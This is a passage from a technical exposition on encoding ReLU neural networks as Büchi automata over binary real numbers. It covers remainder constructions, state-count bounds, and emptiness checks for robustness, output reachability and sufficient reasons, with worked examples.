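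Any Büchi automaton that recognises the relation has, for each d, an accepting run on p_d followed by s_d. Let q_d be the state that one such run reaches after p_d. If q_d and q_e were the same state for two different remainders d and e, we could follow the run on p_e up to that state and continue with the run on s_d. This combined run would be accepting, because Büchi acceptance depends only on what happens infinitely often. But p_e followed by s_d does not satisfy y = c·x, so the states q_d must all be different, and the automaton has at least c + 2 states, one for each remainder.

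Wolper and Boigelot use a similar comparison of continuations to show that their deterministic automaton for integer equations is minimal. Because the sets of continuations are disjoint and not merely different, the argument also works for nondeterministic automata. States before the point must also differ from states after it, since only states before the point can still read a column of points. The minimum is therefore at least 2c + 4 states, and the remainder automaton has at most three states more than the minimum.

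An integer weight of 255, which fits into eight bits, gives 257 remainders, and the largest 16-bit weight, 65,535, gives 65,537. Accepting fewer encodings would hardly reduce these counts, since only the two outermost remainders depend on dual endings.

The number of remainders also grows with a fraction's denominator. For a positive fraction c = n/q in lowest terms, the remainder n·X − q·Y ranges from −n to q, so it can take n + q + 1 values. The same lower-bound argument applies, because n and q have no common factor and every value in the range occurs. The weight 0.33 = 33/100 from Bollig's second example network therefore needs 134 remainders.

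Floating-point weights need far more remainders. The single-precision format stores 1/3 as 11,184,811/2²⁵, and multiplying by this weight exactly requires 44,739,244 remainders. Dividing by 2²⁵ only shifts the binary digits by 25 places, but the tracks must stay aligned at the point, so the automaton has to store the digits of x until it reaches the corresponding places of y.

Sälzer and colleagues bound the size of their multiplication automaton by 2^O(log n + log q). By the lower bound, the exponential dependence on the number of bits is unavoidable, but the exponent in their construction can be several times larger than necessary. For c = 255, they use seven doublings and seven additions. Even with only four remainders per operation, this gives 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, combinations, many of which never lie on an accepting run. The direct construction has 257 remainders. Determinising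 and minimising the larger automaton after the closure step would give the same automaton as the direct construction, but the larger one would have to be built first.

### Weighted sums and biases

A remainder can also handle a whole weighted sum at once. Boigelot and Wolper, in *Representing Arithmetic Constraints with Finite Automata*, treat any equation

a₁·x₁ + … + aₙ·xₙ = b

with integer coefficients, where the output of a node is simply one more variable with a negative coefficient. When the automaton reads a column with digits v₁, …, vₙ, the remainder changes to

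d′ = 2d + a₁·v₁ + … + aₙ·vₙ.

We subtract b once, at the radix point. Boigelot and Wolper instead use separate automata for the integer and fractional parts. Their fractional automaton stores what the unread digits must contribute, which is the negative of the number ours stores.

Let P be the sum of the positive coefficients and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The unread fractional digits contribute at least −N and at most P, so after the point the remainder must lie between −P and N. This gives P + N + 1 values. If the coefficients have a common divisor, only some of these values occur, and we can divide the equation by that divisor first. If all variables are integers and b is not divisible by it, we can reject the equation. For real variables, we can keep b as a fraction on the right-hand side and clear denominators only where necessary.

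The output node of Bollig's second example network shows how much this saves. It computes 0.24·h₁ + 0.84·h₂ + 0.97·h₃ + 0.07, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the outputs of the first layer. Multiplying by 100 gives the equation

24·h₁ + 84·h₂ + 97·h₃ − 100·y = −7.

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 305, so there are 306 remainders after the point. If we used a separate remainder automaton for each multiplication, the weights would need 32, 47 and 198 remainders, and three additions, including the one for the bias, would contribute a factor of four each. Intersecting these automata multiplies the counts, giving about 19 million combinations before we remove the useless ones. The direct construction adds the sizes of the weights instead.

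Large biases require far fewer states than large weights. If i integer columns remain before the point, the remainder must lie between b/2^i − P and b/2^i + N. Far from the point, b/2^i is close to zero, so b affects only about log₂ |b| columns. Wolper and Boigelot's bound for integer equations is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by log₂ |b|. Doubling a weight can therefore almost double the number of states, while doubling an integer bias adds at most one more range of remainders.

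For integer equations, Wolper and Boigelot search backwards from the accepting value b, so they create only states that can reach the accepting state and have no useless ones to discard later. If the remainder after a column with digits v₁, …, vₙ is d, the remainder before it must have been (d − a₁·v₁ − … − aₙ·vₙ)/2, and they keep this value only if it is an integer.

The sign-and-digits notation needs more states than these counts include, because the automaton must also store the sign of each track, which determines whether later digits increase or decrease the remainder. With n inputs and one output, there are 2^(n+1) combinations of signs. In complement notation, where only the first digit counts negatively, the first column leads to the remainder −(a₁·v₁ + … + aₙ·vₙ) and all later columns follow the same rule. For addition, this reduces the remainder automaton from 27 states to nine.

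The sequential encoding, which avoids the exponentially large alphabet, also works with remainders. In Boigelot and Wolper's version, the automaton doubles the remainder and adds a₁·v₁ when it reads the first digit of a column, then adds aᵢ·vᵢ for each later digit. The state must also store the position within the column, so the automaton has more states, but in binary each state has at most two transitions for digits.

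## Assembling the automaton of a whole network

Once we have automata for multiplication by a constant, addition and ReLU, the rest of the construction consists of intersecting automata and deleting tracks. Sälzer and colleagues proceed by induction, using the automata for these operations to build automata for nodes, then layers, then the whole network.

### Nodes, layers and networks

A node with h inputs computes ReLU(c₁·x₁ + … + c_h·x_h + b). Besides the tracks for the node's inputs and output, the construction uses h + 2 extra tracks for the h products, the bias and the sum before ReLU. A separate automaton checks each product, another checks the bias, a third checks the addition, and the ReLU automaton relates the sum to the output. Each automaton allows any digits on the tracks that don't concern it. Their intersection accepts a word if all the intermediate values and the output are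 correct, and deleting the extra tracks leaves the relation between the node's inputs and its output. With a remainder automaton for the whole weighted sum, one extra track is enough.

The nodes of a layer read the same input tracks, and each has its own output track. The automaton for the layer is therefore the intersection of its node automata, and no tracks need to be deleted.

To join two layers, Sälzer and colleagues put the tracks of both side by side. Each output of the first layer must equal the corresponding input of the second, so an equality automaton compares each pair of tracks. They then delete both tracks of every pair, which leaves the inputs of the first layer and the outputs of the second. If the layer automata accept every encoding of the hidden numbers, the two layers can instead share one track for each hidden number, without equality automata. We can join the layers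 in any order because the composition of relations is associative, but the order can affect the size of the intermediate automata.

Since all these automata belong to the eventually-always class, any two accepting runs both stay in accepting states from some point on. The accepting states of the product can therefore be exactly the pairs in which both states are accepting, without the extra marker that general Büchi automata need. Deleting tracks leaves the graph unchanged, so the final automaton belongs to the same class.

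The same assembly also works in logic. Bollig describes a ReLU node with m inputs by the formula

∃z: z = b + a₁·x₁ + … + aₘ·xₘ and ((z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)).

A layer is the conjunction of such formulas, and we join two layers by putting "there exists" in front of the hidden values. An algorithm can write the formula for a whole network in polynomial time, so the exponential growth begins only when we turn the formula into an automaton.

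### The size bound

Sälzer and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that for every ReLU network N there is an automaton of the eventually-always class with 2^O(‖N‖) states that accepts exactly the encodings of N's input-output relation. They define the size ‖N‖ as the sum of log |p| + log q over all weights and biases p/q in lowest terms, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write the network down.

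This measure needs a small correction. A weight of 1 or −1 has size log 1 + log 1 = 0, so a node that adds n inputs with weights of 1 and no bias has size 0 for every n, and the theorem implies that a constant number of states is enough. But the remainder for x₁ + … + xₙ = y takes n + 2 values, from −n to 1, and the lower-bound argument for multiplication shows that every Büchi automaton for this relation needs a separate state for each. Sälzer and colleagues' proof treats the addition automaton inside a node as constant in size, although their construction bounds it by 2^O(n) for n numbers. The proof works if we add one to the size for every weight and bias.

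Intersecting automata multiplies their numbers of states, so the exponents in their size bounds add. For some constant K, the automaton for a weight or bias of corrected size s has at most 2^(K·s) states. The addition automaton of a node with h inputs has 2^O(h) states. Each of the h weights has corrected size at least 1, so h is at most the size of the node, and a larger K also covers the addition automaton and the constant-size ReLU automaton. The automaton for a node of size s therefore has at most 2^(K·s) states, and the exponents add over the nodes of a layer and over the layers. Joining two layers requires a nine-state equality automaton for each hidden node, which adds a constant to the exponent per hidden node. Deleting tracks adds no states. The total exponent is therefore at most a constant times the size of the network.

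With remainders, the exponent is much smaller. Suppose a node has 100 inputs and integer weights of at most 255 in absolute value. The absolute values of the weights and the output's coefficient add up to at most 25,501. The node therefore has at most 25,502 remainders after the point, which is less than 2¹⁵. This assumes complement notation, in which the automaton doesn't have to store signs. The node adds about 15 to the exponent, whereas the general bound includes eight bits for each of the 100 weights. Even so, a layer of 50 such nodes has up to about 2⁷³⁰ combinations of remainders.

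### A network for the absolute value

These bounds limit the size of the product, but the automaton for a particular function can be far smaller. The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, is small enough to follow through the whole construction. It has two hidden nodes, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and an output node that adds them. If the layers share tracks, we need four tracks and three automata:

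- the eleven-state ReLU automaton for x and h₁;
- the same automaton for x and h₂, with plus and minus exchanged on the track of x;
- the 27-state remainder automaton for y = h₁ + h₂.

For x = −2.5, the tracks can hold these digits:

```
x:   −  1 0 . 1 0 0 0 …
h₁:  +  0 0 . 0 0 0 0 …
h₂:  +  1 0 . 1 0 0 0 …
y:   +  1 0 . 1 0 0 0 …
```

The first automaton reads the minus sign of x and then allows any digits for x but only zeros for h₁. The second treats x as positive and stays in the mode Same, because x and h₂ have identical digits. In the third, the remainder is always 0. All three accept, so the final automaton accepts the word left after deleting h₁ and h₂, which has −2.5 on one track and 2.5 on the other.

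Other hidden digits would have worked too. The zero on h₁ could have a minus sign. h₂ could also be 10.0111…, in which case the second automaton moves to First ahead after the first fractional column, and the remainder in the third automaton changes to −1 and stays there. After the deletion, the same word for x and y has several accepting runs, so the automaton is nondeterministic.

The number of states varies enormously with the stage at which we count them:

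| Stage | States |
|---|---|
| Product of all automata in the general recipe | about 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Product of the three automata above | 3,267 |
| States of this product that lie on some accepting run | 81 |
| Minimal deterministic automaton for x and y | 9 |

The first figure includes steps that do nothing in this network. In each hidden node, the general recipe multiplies x by 1 or −1 (nine states), writes a bias of 0 on a track (three states), adds it (27 states) and applies ReLU (eleven states), which gives 9 · 3 · 27 · 11 = 8,019 combinations per node. In the output node, two multiplications, a bias and two additions give 177,147, and comparing the two pairs of hidden tracks contributes another factor of 81. Multiplying all of these gives the first figure. Leaving out the unnecessary steps reduces it to 11 · 11 · 27 = 3,267.

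Most of the 3,267 combinations are contradictory. For example, the states of the three automata may conflict on whether the point has passed, or on which hidden values must be zero. For each sign of x, 40 combinations can occur in an accepting run, and the start state brings the total to 81. These 81 states mostly handle different ways of writing the hidden numbers, which no longer matter once we delete h₁ and h₂.

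The minimal automaton is the equality automaton with two transitions from the start state exchanged, so that the signs (−, +) lead to Same and (−, −) to Both zero. If y has a plus sign, the automaton compares the digits of x and y and ignores the sign of x. If y has a minus sign, both numbers must be zero. Sälzer and colleagues build this automaton directly when they need absolute values to measure distances between inputs. Each of the automaton's nine states accepts a different set of continuations, so no equivalent deterministic automaton has fewer states.

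The minimal deterministic weak automaton depends only on the set of words it accepts, so two networks that compute the same function have the same minimal automaton, whatever their architecture. The numbers of nodes and weights limit the size of the product, but the size of the minimal automaton depends only on the function.

Klaedtke, in *Bounds on the Automata Size for Presburger Arithmetic*, found a similar difference for formulas about integers. When the automaton's size is estimated step by step, each alternation between "for all" and "there exists" can add another exponential to the estimate, so no fixed number of exponentials covers every formula. Klaedtke instead compared the automata with quantifier-free formulas for the same sets, and proved that the size of the minimal deterministic automaton is at most triply exponential in the length of the formula.

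We still have to build the intermediate automata before we can minimise the last one. Minimising after each step removes useless combinations early, but each intermediate automaton must be large enough to represent its own relation, which may still include hidden tracks.

### Hidden values that need more digits

In the network for |x|, the hidden values are never larger than |x|, so they fit into the integer digits that x and y already have. Other networks can need more integer digits for their hidden values. For example, the network y = ReLU(8x)/8 computes the same function as ReLU(x), using one hidden node, h = ReLU(8x), and an output weight of 1/8. At x = 1, the hidden value is 8, which takes four integer digits if written as 1000.000… and three if written as 111.111….

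All tracks of a well-formed word have the same number of integer digits, so x and y must have at least three as well. After we delete h, the automaton accepts +001.000… on both tracks but rejects +01.000… and +1.000…, although these also encode the correct pair (1, 1). It rejects the shortest encodings of every x greater than 1/8 for the same reason. Sälzer and colleagues state in their theorem that an automaton accepting all encodings exists. One does exist for this network, but the construction in their proof does not produce it.

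Bollig's closure operation restores the missing encodings by adding transitions from the start state that skip leading columns of zeros.

In the example, let x and y have the digits 0001 before the point and h the digits 1000. The construction compares h with 8·x and with 8·y, and since x and y have the same digits, both remainders are the same:

| Column (x, h, y) | Column after deleting h | Remainder |
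|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | −2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | −4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Once h is removed, the first three columns contain only zeros. The closure operation therefore adds a transition for the signs (+, +) from the start state directly to the state with remainder −4. When both tracks contain +1.000…, the automaton can now take this transition and then read (1, 1), which changes the remainder to 2·(−4) + 8 = 0. It accepts because the remaining digits are all zeros.

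The operation adds no incorrect pairs, because each new run is an old run with some columns of leading zeros left out, and leading zeros do not change the numbers. It also adds no states, so the bound in the theorem still holds. However, it can make a deterministic automaton nondeterministic, since several of the new transitions may have the same signs.

Boigelot and colleagues make the same repair to automata on real vectors, using existing algorithms for finite words. These algorithms still work because, until it reaches the radix point, such an automaton behaves like one that reads only integers.

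After closure and minimisation, the automaton for ReLU(8x)/8 is the eleven-state ReLU automaton. No automaton that still had the track for h could be this small, because for positive x the relation between x and h is multiplication by 8, which requires at least 2·8 + 4 = 20 states. Deleting a track can therefore make the minimal automaton smaller, although making the result deterministic can also make it larger.

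### Emptiness checks and complements

Emptiness checks give the right answer even without the closure step, because the construction preserves a weaker property. The automaton accepts no incorrect tuple of numbers, and for each correct tuple there is a length L such that it accepts all encodings with at least L integer digits.

This property holds for the automata for single operations. If two automata have it, so does their intersection, since we can take the larger of the two lengths for each tuple. When we delete a track, a tuple of the remaining numbers is correct if some value for the deleted number completes it to a correct tuple. The old automaton accepts all sufficiently long encodings of the completed tuple, so the new one accepts all sufficiently long encodings of the remaining numbers. The language is therefore empty exactly if the relation is empty.

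Taking the complement destroys this property, because the missing short encodings of correct tuples become accepted words. For example, to prove that ReLU(8x)/8 and ReLU(x) are the same function, we could intersect the complement of the first network's automaton with the eleven-state ReLU automaton and check whether the result is empty. Without the closure step, the intersection contains the word with +1.000… on both tracks, so the check would report x = 1 and y = 1 as a counterexample, although the network outputs 1 on this input.

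To translate "there is no value such that …" without producing the false counterexample, Bollig deletes the track, applies the closure operation and only then takes the complement. He then intersects the result with the automaton for well-formed words, because the complement also contains every ill-formed word.

### Whether the exponential growth is avoidable

Sälzer and colleagues claim that the exponential growth is unavoidable unless P = NP, because the translation can be used to decide output reachability, the NP-complete problem of whether some input in a given region produces an output in another given region. Suppose an algorithm could translate every network into an equivalent automaton in polynomial time. We could then intersect this automaton with small automata for the two regions and check whether the result accepts any word. The problem is NP-complete even for simple regions,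 which can have very small automata. For example, three states are enough to check that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, since the automaton only has to check for plus signs and for zeros before the point. If the labels are stored so that we can quickly tell whether a transition allows any column, the whole procedure would take polynomial time, and so P would equal NP.

This argument does not fully support the claim. P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time translation, but not one that takes time n^(log n), which grows much more slowly than an exponential function. The argument also concerns only the time needed to find the automaton, not its size, so every network might have a small automaton that is hard to compute.

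We can rule out both possibilities by counting states, without any assumption about P and NP. A single node with weight 2^k has size about k, but the lower bound for multiplication implies that every Büchi automaton for y = 2^k·x has at least 2^k + 2 states. The theorem's bound is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

The growth also occurs with small weights, because a chain of k nodes with weight 2 computes 2^k·x. It occurs in shallow networks too. For example, a single layer of n nodes can double n separate inputs, so that yᵢ = 2xᵢ for each i. For each pair of tracks, the remainder can take four values, from −2 to 1. The pairs are independent, so all 4ⁿ combinations occur, and as with a single multiplication, different combinations have disjoint sets of continuations. Every Büchi automaton for this layer therefore has at least 4ⁿ states. Klaedtke also proved an unconditional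 lower bound for integer arithmetic, using a family of formulas whose automata need at least triply exponentially many states, even if they are nondeterministic.

The networks behind these lower bounds can still be easy to verify. To find the largest value of 2^k·x on an interval, we only need to multiply its right endpoint by 2^k, and we can check the n doublings one at a time. The difficulty comes from putting the whole relation into one automaton that reads all tracks in parallel, and other representations can avoid it. The argument from NP-completeness, however, applies to other representations too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time translation can turn every network into a form that we can combine with simple regions and test for emptiness in polynomial time.

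## Checking robustness, reachability and explanations by an emptiness check

To check a property of a network, we intersect the network's automaton with automata that describe violations of the property, then test whether the result accepts any word. A property usually requires every input in a region D_in to have its output in a set D_out (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025), so a single accepted word refutes it. None of the checks below complements a network's automaton, so any short encodings missing from it do not affect the results.

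### Robustness

Sälzer and colleagues specify robustness by a rational reference input r, a rational distance d and a class h. A network with outputs y₁, …, yₙ has the property if yₕ > yⱼ for every other class j, on every input x with

|r₁ − x₁| + … + |rₘ − xₘ| ≤ d.

The left-hand side is the 1-norm of r − x, also called the Manhattan distance. Since r lies in the region, h must be the class of r.

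Most classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns the outputs into probabilities by replacing yᵢ with e^(yᵢ) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(yₙ)). A ReLU network cannot compute this function, but we can drop the layer. All n fractions have the same positive denominator, and the exponential function is strictly increasing, so softmax preserves the order of the outputs, including ties.

Dropping softmax is safe only for properties that depend only on this order. Suppose there are two classes and we require a probability of at least 0.9 for the first. This means y₁ − y₂ ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.197. Because ln 9 is irrational, no Büchi automaton can check this threshold exactly, so we would have to use a rational number slightly above or below it. The same issue arises for binary classifiers, which, as Bollig notes, often have a single output z and choose the class by comparing 1/(1 + e^(−z)) with a threshold. For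 the threshold 1/2, we can compare z with 0 instead, but every other rational threshold between 0 and 1 leads to an irrational bound on z.

The robustness check intersects three automata:

- an input automaton, which accepts if x lies within distance d of r;
- the network automaton, which accepts if y is the network's output on x;
- an output automaton, which accepts if yₕ ≤ yⱼ for some class j other than h.

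A word in the intersection encodes an input in the region for which the output for class h is not strictly the largest. The network is therefore robust if and only if the intersection is empty.

The output automaton must check a ≤ b for two tracks, so we extend the equality automaton. If both signs are plus, the run starts in the mode Same. If the first difference is (0, 1), b is ahead. The remaining digits of a can at most close the gap, so a ≤ b holds whatever follows, and the run moves to a new mode, Free, which allows all digits. If the first difference is (1, 0), the run enters First ahead as before. If both signs are minus, a and b exchange roles, which requires a second copy of Same. The signs (−, +) lead directly to Free, and (+, −) to Both zero. The automaton has a start state and two copies of each of the six modes, one for before the point and one for after it, which gives 13 states.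 It is deterministic and belongs to the eventually-always class.

With ten classes, the output automaton is the union of nine such comparisons. A union adds the numbers of states, so 9 · 13 + 1 = 118 states are enough. Describing the outputs where yₕ is strictly the largest would instead require intersecting nine comparisons, which multiplies the numbers of states. We can also run nine separate emptiness checks with one comparison each. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) divides the problem this way for a different kind of network. For each competing class j, its method finds the smallest margin yₕ − yⱼ in the region and accepts only if it is positive.

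### The input region and the choice of norm

For the 1-norm, the input automaton of Sälzer and colleagues uses 4m + 2 extra tracks. Four tracks per input hold rⱼ, −xⱼ, their sum and its absolute value, and the last two tracks hold the total of these absolute values and d. A comparison automaton checks that the total is at most d, and the construction then deletes the extra tracks. The resulting automaton can be exponentially large in the number of bits needed to write r and d.

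Under the largest-coordinate norm, or maximum norm, the region contains every x with |rⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ d for each j separately. This region is a box, and we can describe it by comparing each track with the two constants rⱼ − d and rⱼ + d. No automaton has to add anything across tracks. In terms of linear inequalities, a box takes 2m of them. The 1-norm region takes 2^m, one for each choice of signs in

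±(x₁ − r₁) ± … ± (xₘ − rₘ) ≤ d.

For ten inputs, that is 20 inequalities against 1,024. The extra tracks for absolute values avoid writing out the longer list.

The box is easier to describe, but its finished automaton can be larger. Let every rⱼ be 1/2 and let d be 1/4, so each input lies between 1/4 and 3/4. All digits before the point must be 0. After the first fractional digit, each track is in one of two situations, depending on whether its number is in the lower or upper half of the unit interval. After the second, it is in one of three: all further digits are allowed (after 01 or 10), only 1s (after 00), or only 0s (after 11). The tracks are independent, so the minimal deterministic automaton has 3^m + 2^m + 3 states, where the last three cover everything up to and including the point.

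For the 1-norm region with the same r and d, the first fractional digits also determine on which side of 1/2 each input lies. The automaton has to store these m sides and only one other number, shared by all inputs, for how much of the total distance is left. Once the unread digits can no longer use up this distance, the automaton no longer has to store the sides. The minimal deterministic automaton has (m + 1) · 2^m + 4 states. The two formulas agree for one or two inputs, but for ten inputs the box needs 60,076 states and the 1-norm region 11,268.

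Nondeterminism does not avoid the exponential growth in either case. After the first fractional digit, there are 2^m prefixes. Each has a continuation that makes every input equal to 1/2, with 1s forever after a 0 and 0s forever after a 1. Attaching the continuation of one prefix to a different prefix makes at least one input 0 or 1, which is outside both regions. The accepting runs must therefore pass through 2^m different states, as with multiplication by a constant.

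By contrast, the box from 0 to 1 needed only three states, with 1 written as 0.111…. So the size of the input automaton depends heavily on where the region's sides fall in the binary grid, as well as on the norm.

For the same d, the maximum-norm box contains the 1-norm region, so robustness in the box is the stronger property. On a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with d = 0.1, the box allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.1 at once, while the 1-norm limits the changes to 0.1 in total. Both norms keep the constraints linear. Wurm (2024) showed in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that, with either norm and piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, most of the robustness and minimisation problems he studied are in P or NP.

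### A worked classifier

Consider a classifier with one input x and the outputs y₁ = x and y₂ = ReLU(2x − 1). Written as a ReLU network, it has three hidden nodes, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and ReLU(2x − 1). The first output is y₁ = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and the second is the value of the third hidden node. The reference input is 1/2, which belongs to class 1.

| x | y₁ | y₂ | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
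| 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | class 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | class 1 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | class 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |

The condition y₁ ≤ y₂ holds exactly if x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1. If we intersect the network automaton with the output automaton and delete both output tracks, the result therefore accepts these encodings of x:

- a minus sign followed by any digits;
- a plus sign followed by 0s only;
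- a plus sign with at least one 1 before the point;
- a plus sign with only 0s before the point and only 1s after it.

For d = 1/4, the region runs from 1/4 to 3/4. The input automaton accepts words with a plus sign, zeros before the point, and a fraction that either starts with 01 or 10, or equals 00111… or 11000…. None of these words is on the list above, so the intersection is empty and the classifier is robust.

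For d = 1/2, the region runs from 0 to 1. The intersection now accepts the encodings of 0, which are all zeros with either sign, and both kinds of encoding of 1, such as +1.000… and +0.111…. The classifier is not robust at this distance because the definition requires the output for class 1 to be strictly larger, and the outputs are equal at both endpoints.

Because of these ties, the output automaton must check "less than or equal". If it checked y₁ < y₂, the intersection for d = 1/2 would be empty, since no input between 0 and 1 gives class 2 the larger output, and we would wrongly conclude that the property holds. The formula in Sälzer and colleagues' proof correctly uses "≤", but their description of it in words can be read as requiring yₕ to be less than or equal to every other output. The formula is a union, so yₕ only has to be less than or equal to at least one of them. The check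 needs this weaker condition because with outputs (2, 3, 1), class 1 does not have the largest output even though it beats class 3.

The example also has no largest robust distance. The classifier is robust for every d below 1/2 but not for 1/2 itself.

Other conventions for ties lead to other output automata. Bollig assigns an input to the lowest-numbered class among those with the largest output. Under this rule, 0 and 1 both belong to class 1, and the classifier is robust for d = 1/2. To check robustness for class h, we would then use yₕ ≤ yⱼ for the classes before h and yₕ < yⱼ for those after it. An automaton for a < b has to reject equal numbers whose digits differ only because of dual endings. For two positive numbers, for example, after the column (0, 1) it has to read some column other than (1, 0) before it allows all digits. Bollig's robustness formula, however, compares the sets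 of all classes that share the largest output instead of using the tie-breaking rule. This set is {1} at x = 1/2 and {1, 2} at x = 1, so the tie counts as a violation.

### From an accepting cycle to a counterexample

For d = 1/2, the emptiness check may return a path that reads the column of plus signs, a column of zeros and the column of points, and a cycle that reads (1, 1, 1). All three tracks then hold +0.111…, so the input is x = 1 and the outputs are (1, 1).

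A small change to the network produces a less obvious counterexample. Let y₂ = ReLU(4x − 2) and d = 1/6, so that x ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. Then y₁ ≤ y₂ holds only if x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 2/3, so the only violation in the region is x = 2/3, where both outputs are also 2/3. In binary, 2/3 is 0.101010…, which has no dual encoding. To check 4x − y₂ = 2, a remainder automaton starts at 0 and subtracts 2 at the binary point, which leaves −2. The column (1, 1) changes this to 2 · (−2) + 4 − 1 = −1, and (0, 0) changes it back to −2. The accepting cycle therefore has two columns, and each track repeats the block 10. This block is 2 as a binary integer, so the value of each track is 2/(2² − 1) = 2/3.

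We can confirm the counterexample without relying on the automaton construction by running the network once on x = 2/3 with exact fractions. If the language is empty, there is no counterexample to run, so we have to trust that every step of the construction was correct.

This counterexample disappears if we round it to single precision. The two single-precision numbers closest to 2/3 are 11,184,810/2²⁴ and 11,184,811/2²⁴. The first is slightly below 2/3, and the network assigns it to class 1. The second is slightly above 2/3 and belongs to class 2, but it lies outside the region. So the mathematical network violates the property, but a program that accepts only single-precision inputs has no violating input here.

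The cycle can be much longer than the fraction itself. For example, the binary expansion of 1/101 repeats every 100 digits, so if 1/101 were the only violating input, every accepting cycle would have to contain at least 100 columns. If the violating inputs fill an interval, some of them have short expansions, and a search for short paths and cycles can find one.

Constraint solvers divide their answers in the same way. In the experiments in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for ReLU networks, "SAT" meant the solver had found an adversarial input in the neighbourhood, and "UNSAT" meant there was none. After we delete the output tracks, however, the automaton describes every violating input in the region rather than a single example, as in the list of encodings for the classifier above.

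We can get a yes-or-no answer without storing the whole intersection. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2023), in *On Challenges and Opportunities in the Translation of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that emptiness is in NLOGSPACE, the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve with memory logarithmic in the size of its input. The algorithm guesses a path one transition at a time and stores only the current state, the accepting state to which it must return, and a counter. In a product of many small automata, a state is a list of their current states, so a program can generate states as the search reaches them and may find a violation early. If there is no violation, the program has to search every reachable state, and there can be exponentially many.

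### Output reachability

Robustness fixes the shape of the input region and the kind of bad output. Output reachability allows any input and output regions that we can each describe by finitely many inequalities of the form c₁·x₁ + … + cₘ·xₘ ≤ b with rational coefficients. The question is whether some input in the input region has an output in the output region. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) defines the general verification problem for neural networks in the same way, with a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output.

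Each inequality needs its own automaton, which we can build with a small change to the remainder construction for equations. With integer coefficients, the remainder for an equation had to lie between −P and N after the point, where P is the sum of the positive coefficients and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. An inequality holds whatever digits follow if its remainder is −P or less, so we can merge all these values into one state that allows any digits. If the remainder is greater than N, the inequality must fail. The merged state and the values from −P + 1 to N give P + N + 1 states after the point, the same number as for the corresponding equation. For a ≤ b with two plus signs, the three states are Free, Same and First ahead.

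We intersect the network automaton with the automata for all the inequalities. The resulting automaton accepts exactly the words that encode an input and its output satisfying these inequalities, so the output set is reachable exactly if its language is not empty.

The reachability theorem in Sälzer and colleagues states the emptiness condition backwards. They define "N satisfies P" to mean that a suitable input exists, but the theorem claims that N satisfies P if and only if the automaton's language is empty. The automaton in their proof is correct, and the proof describes it as accepting the inputs that satisfy both specifications, so replacing "= ∅" with "≠ ∅" repairs the theorem. The slip is easy to make because the robustness theorem has the same form. Robustness is a claim about all inputs in the region and holds when the language is empty, whereas reachability requires only one input,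 usually one with an unwanted output.

The same automaton also answers the opposite question, whether every input in the region avoids the given output set. The answer is yes if the automaton's language is empty. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that complete verifiers certify this kind of statement, that every allowed input has an acceptable output. It proves that deciding whether such a statement holds is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks of width 4. A "no" answer to a coNP problem has a short, easily checked proof, which here is a counterexample.

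Robustness in a box is a special case of reachability. In the worked classifier with d = 1/2, the input inequalities are −x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1, and the output inequality is y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0. With more than two classes, the condition that some other class's output is at least as large can't be written as a single list of inequalities that must all hold, so we need one reachability check for each competing class, or the union automaton from the robustness check. Because robustness requires a strict lead, its violations can be specified using only "≤".

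### Sufficient reasons

An emptiness check can also help explain a single decision. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes photographs of dogs and pigs. We would trust it more if we could prove that its answer depends on the shape of the snout. A set I of input features is a sufficient reason for the network's output on an input r if the network gives the same output on every input that agrees with r on the features in I.

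To find a violation, Sälzer and colleagues run two copies of the network automaton in parallel, on 2(m + n) tracks. The first copy reads an input x and its output y, and the second reads x′ and y′. Other automata check that x′ = r, that x and x′ agree on the features in I, and that y and y′ differ in at least one component. If the intersection is empty, I is a sufficient reason. Otherwise, an accepted word gives an input that agrees with r on I but has a different output.

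The last condition requires an automaton for "these two tracks hold different numbers". Sälzer and colleagues build it as the union of a < b and b < a, because nondeterministic weak automata are not closed under complement. We can also modify the nine-state equality automaton directly, because it is deterministic. We add a mode called Different, which a run enters when it reads a column for which the equality automaton has no transition. After that, the run may read any digits. Different has one state before the point and one after it, which brings the total to eleven states. The state after the point is the only accepting state in the new automaton.

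We can drop the second copy of the network. Since r is a fixed rational vector, we can compute N(r) once with exact fractions and compare y with the resulting constants. This leaves one copy of the network and m + n tracks.

The definition is also stricter than we usually want for classifiers, because it requires every output to stay exactly the same. Suppose a network has inputs between 0 and 1 and the outputs y₁ = ReLU(2x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let r = (1, 0). The outputs are (2, 0), so r belongs to class 1. If we fix x₁ = 1, then y₁ = 2 and y₂ is at most 1, so the first feature alone guarantees the class. But the input (1, 1) has the outputs (2, 1), so under the original definition only both features together are a sufficient reason. To check only whether the class stays the same, we replace the condition that the outputs differ with the output automaton from the robustness check. The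 second feature alone is not sufficient in this sense either, because (0, 0) produces a tie.

The example also depends on the range of the inputs. If x₂ could be any real number, x₂ = 3 would change the class, and the first feature would no longer be sufficient. For images, it therefore makes sense to intersect with an automaton that accepts only inputs whose pixels are all in the valid range.

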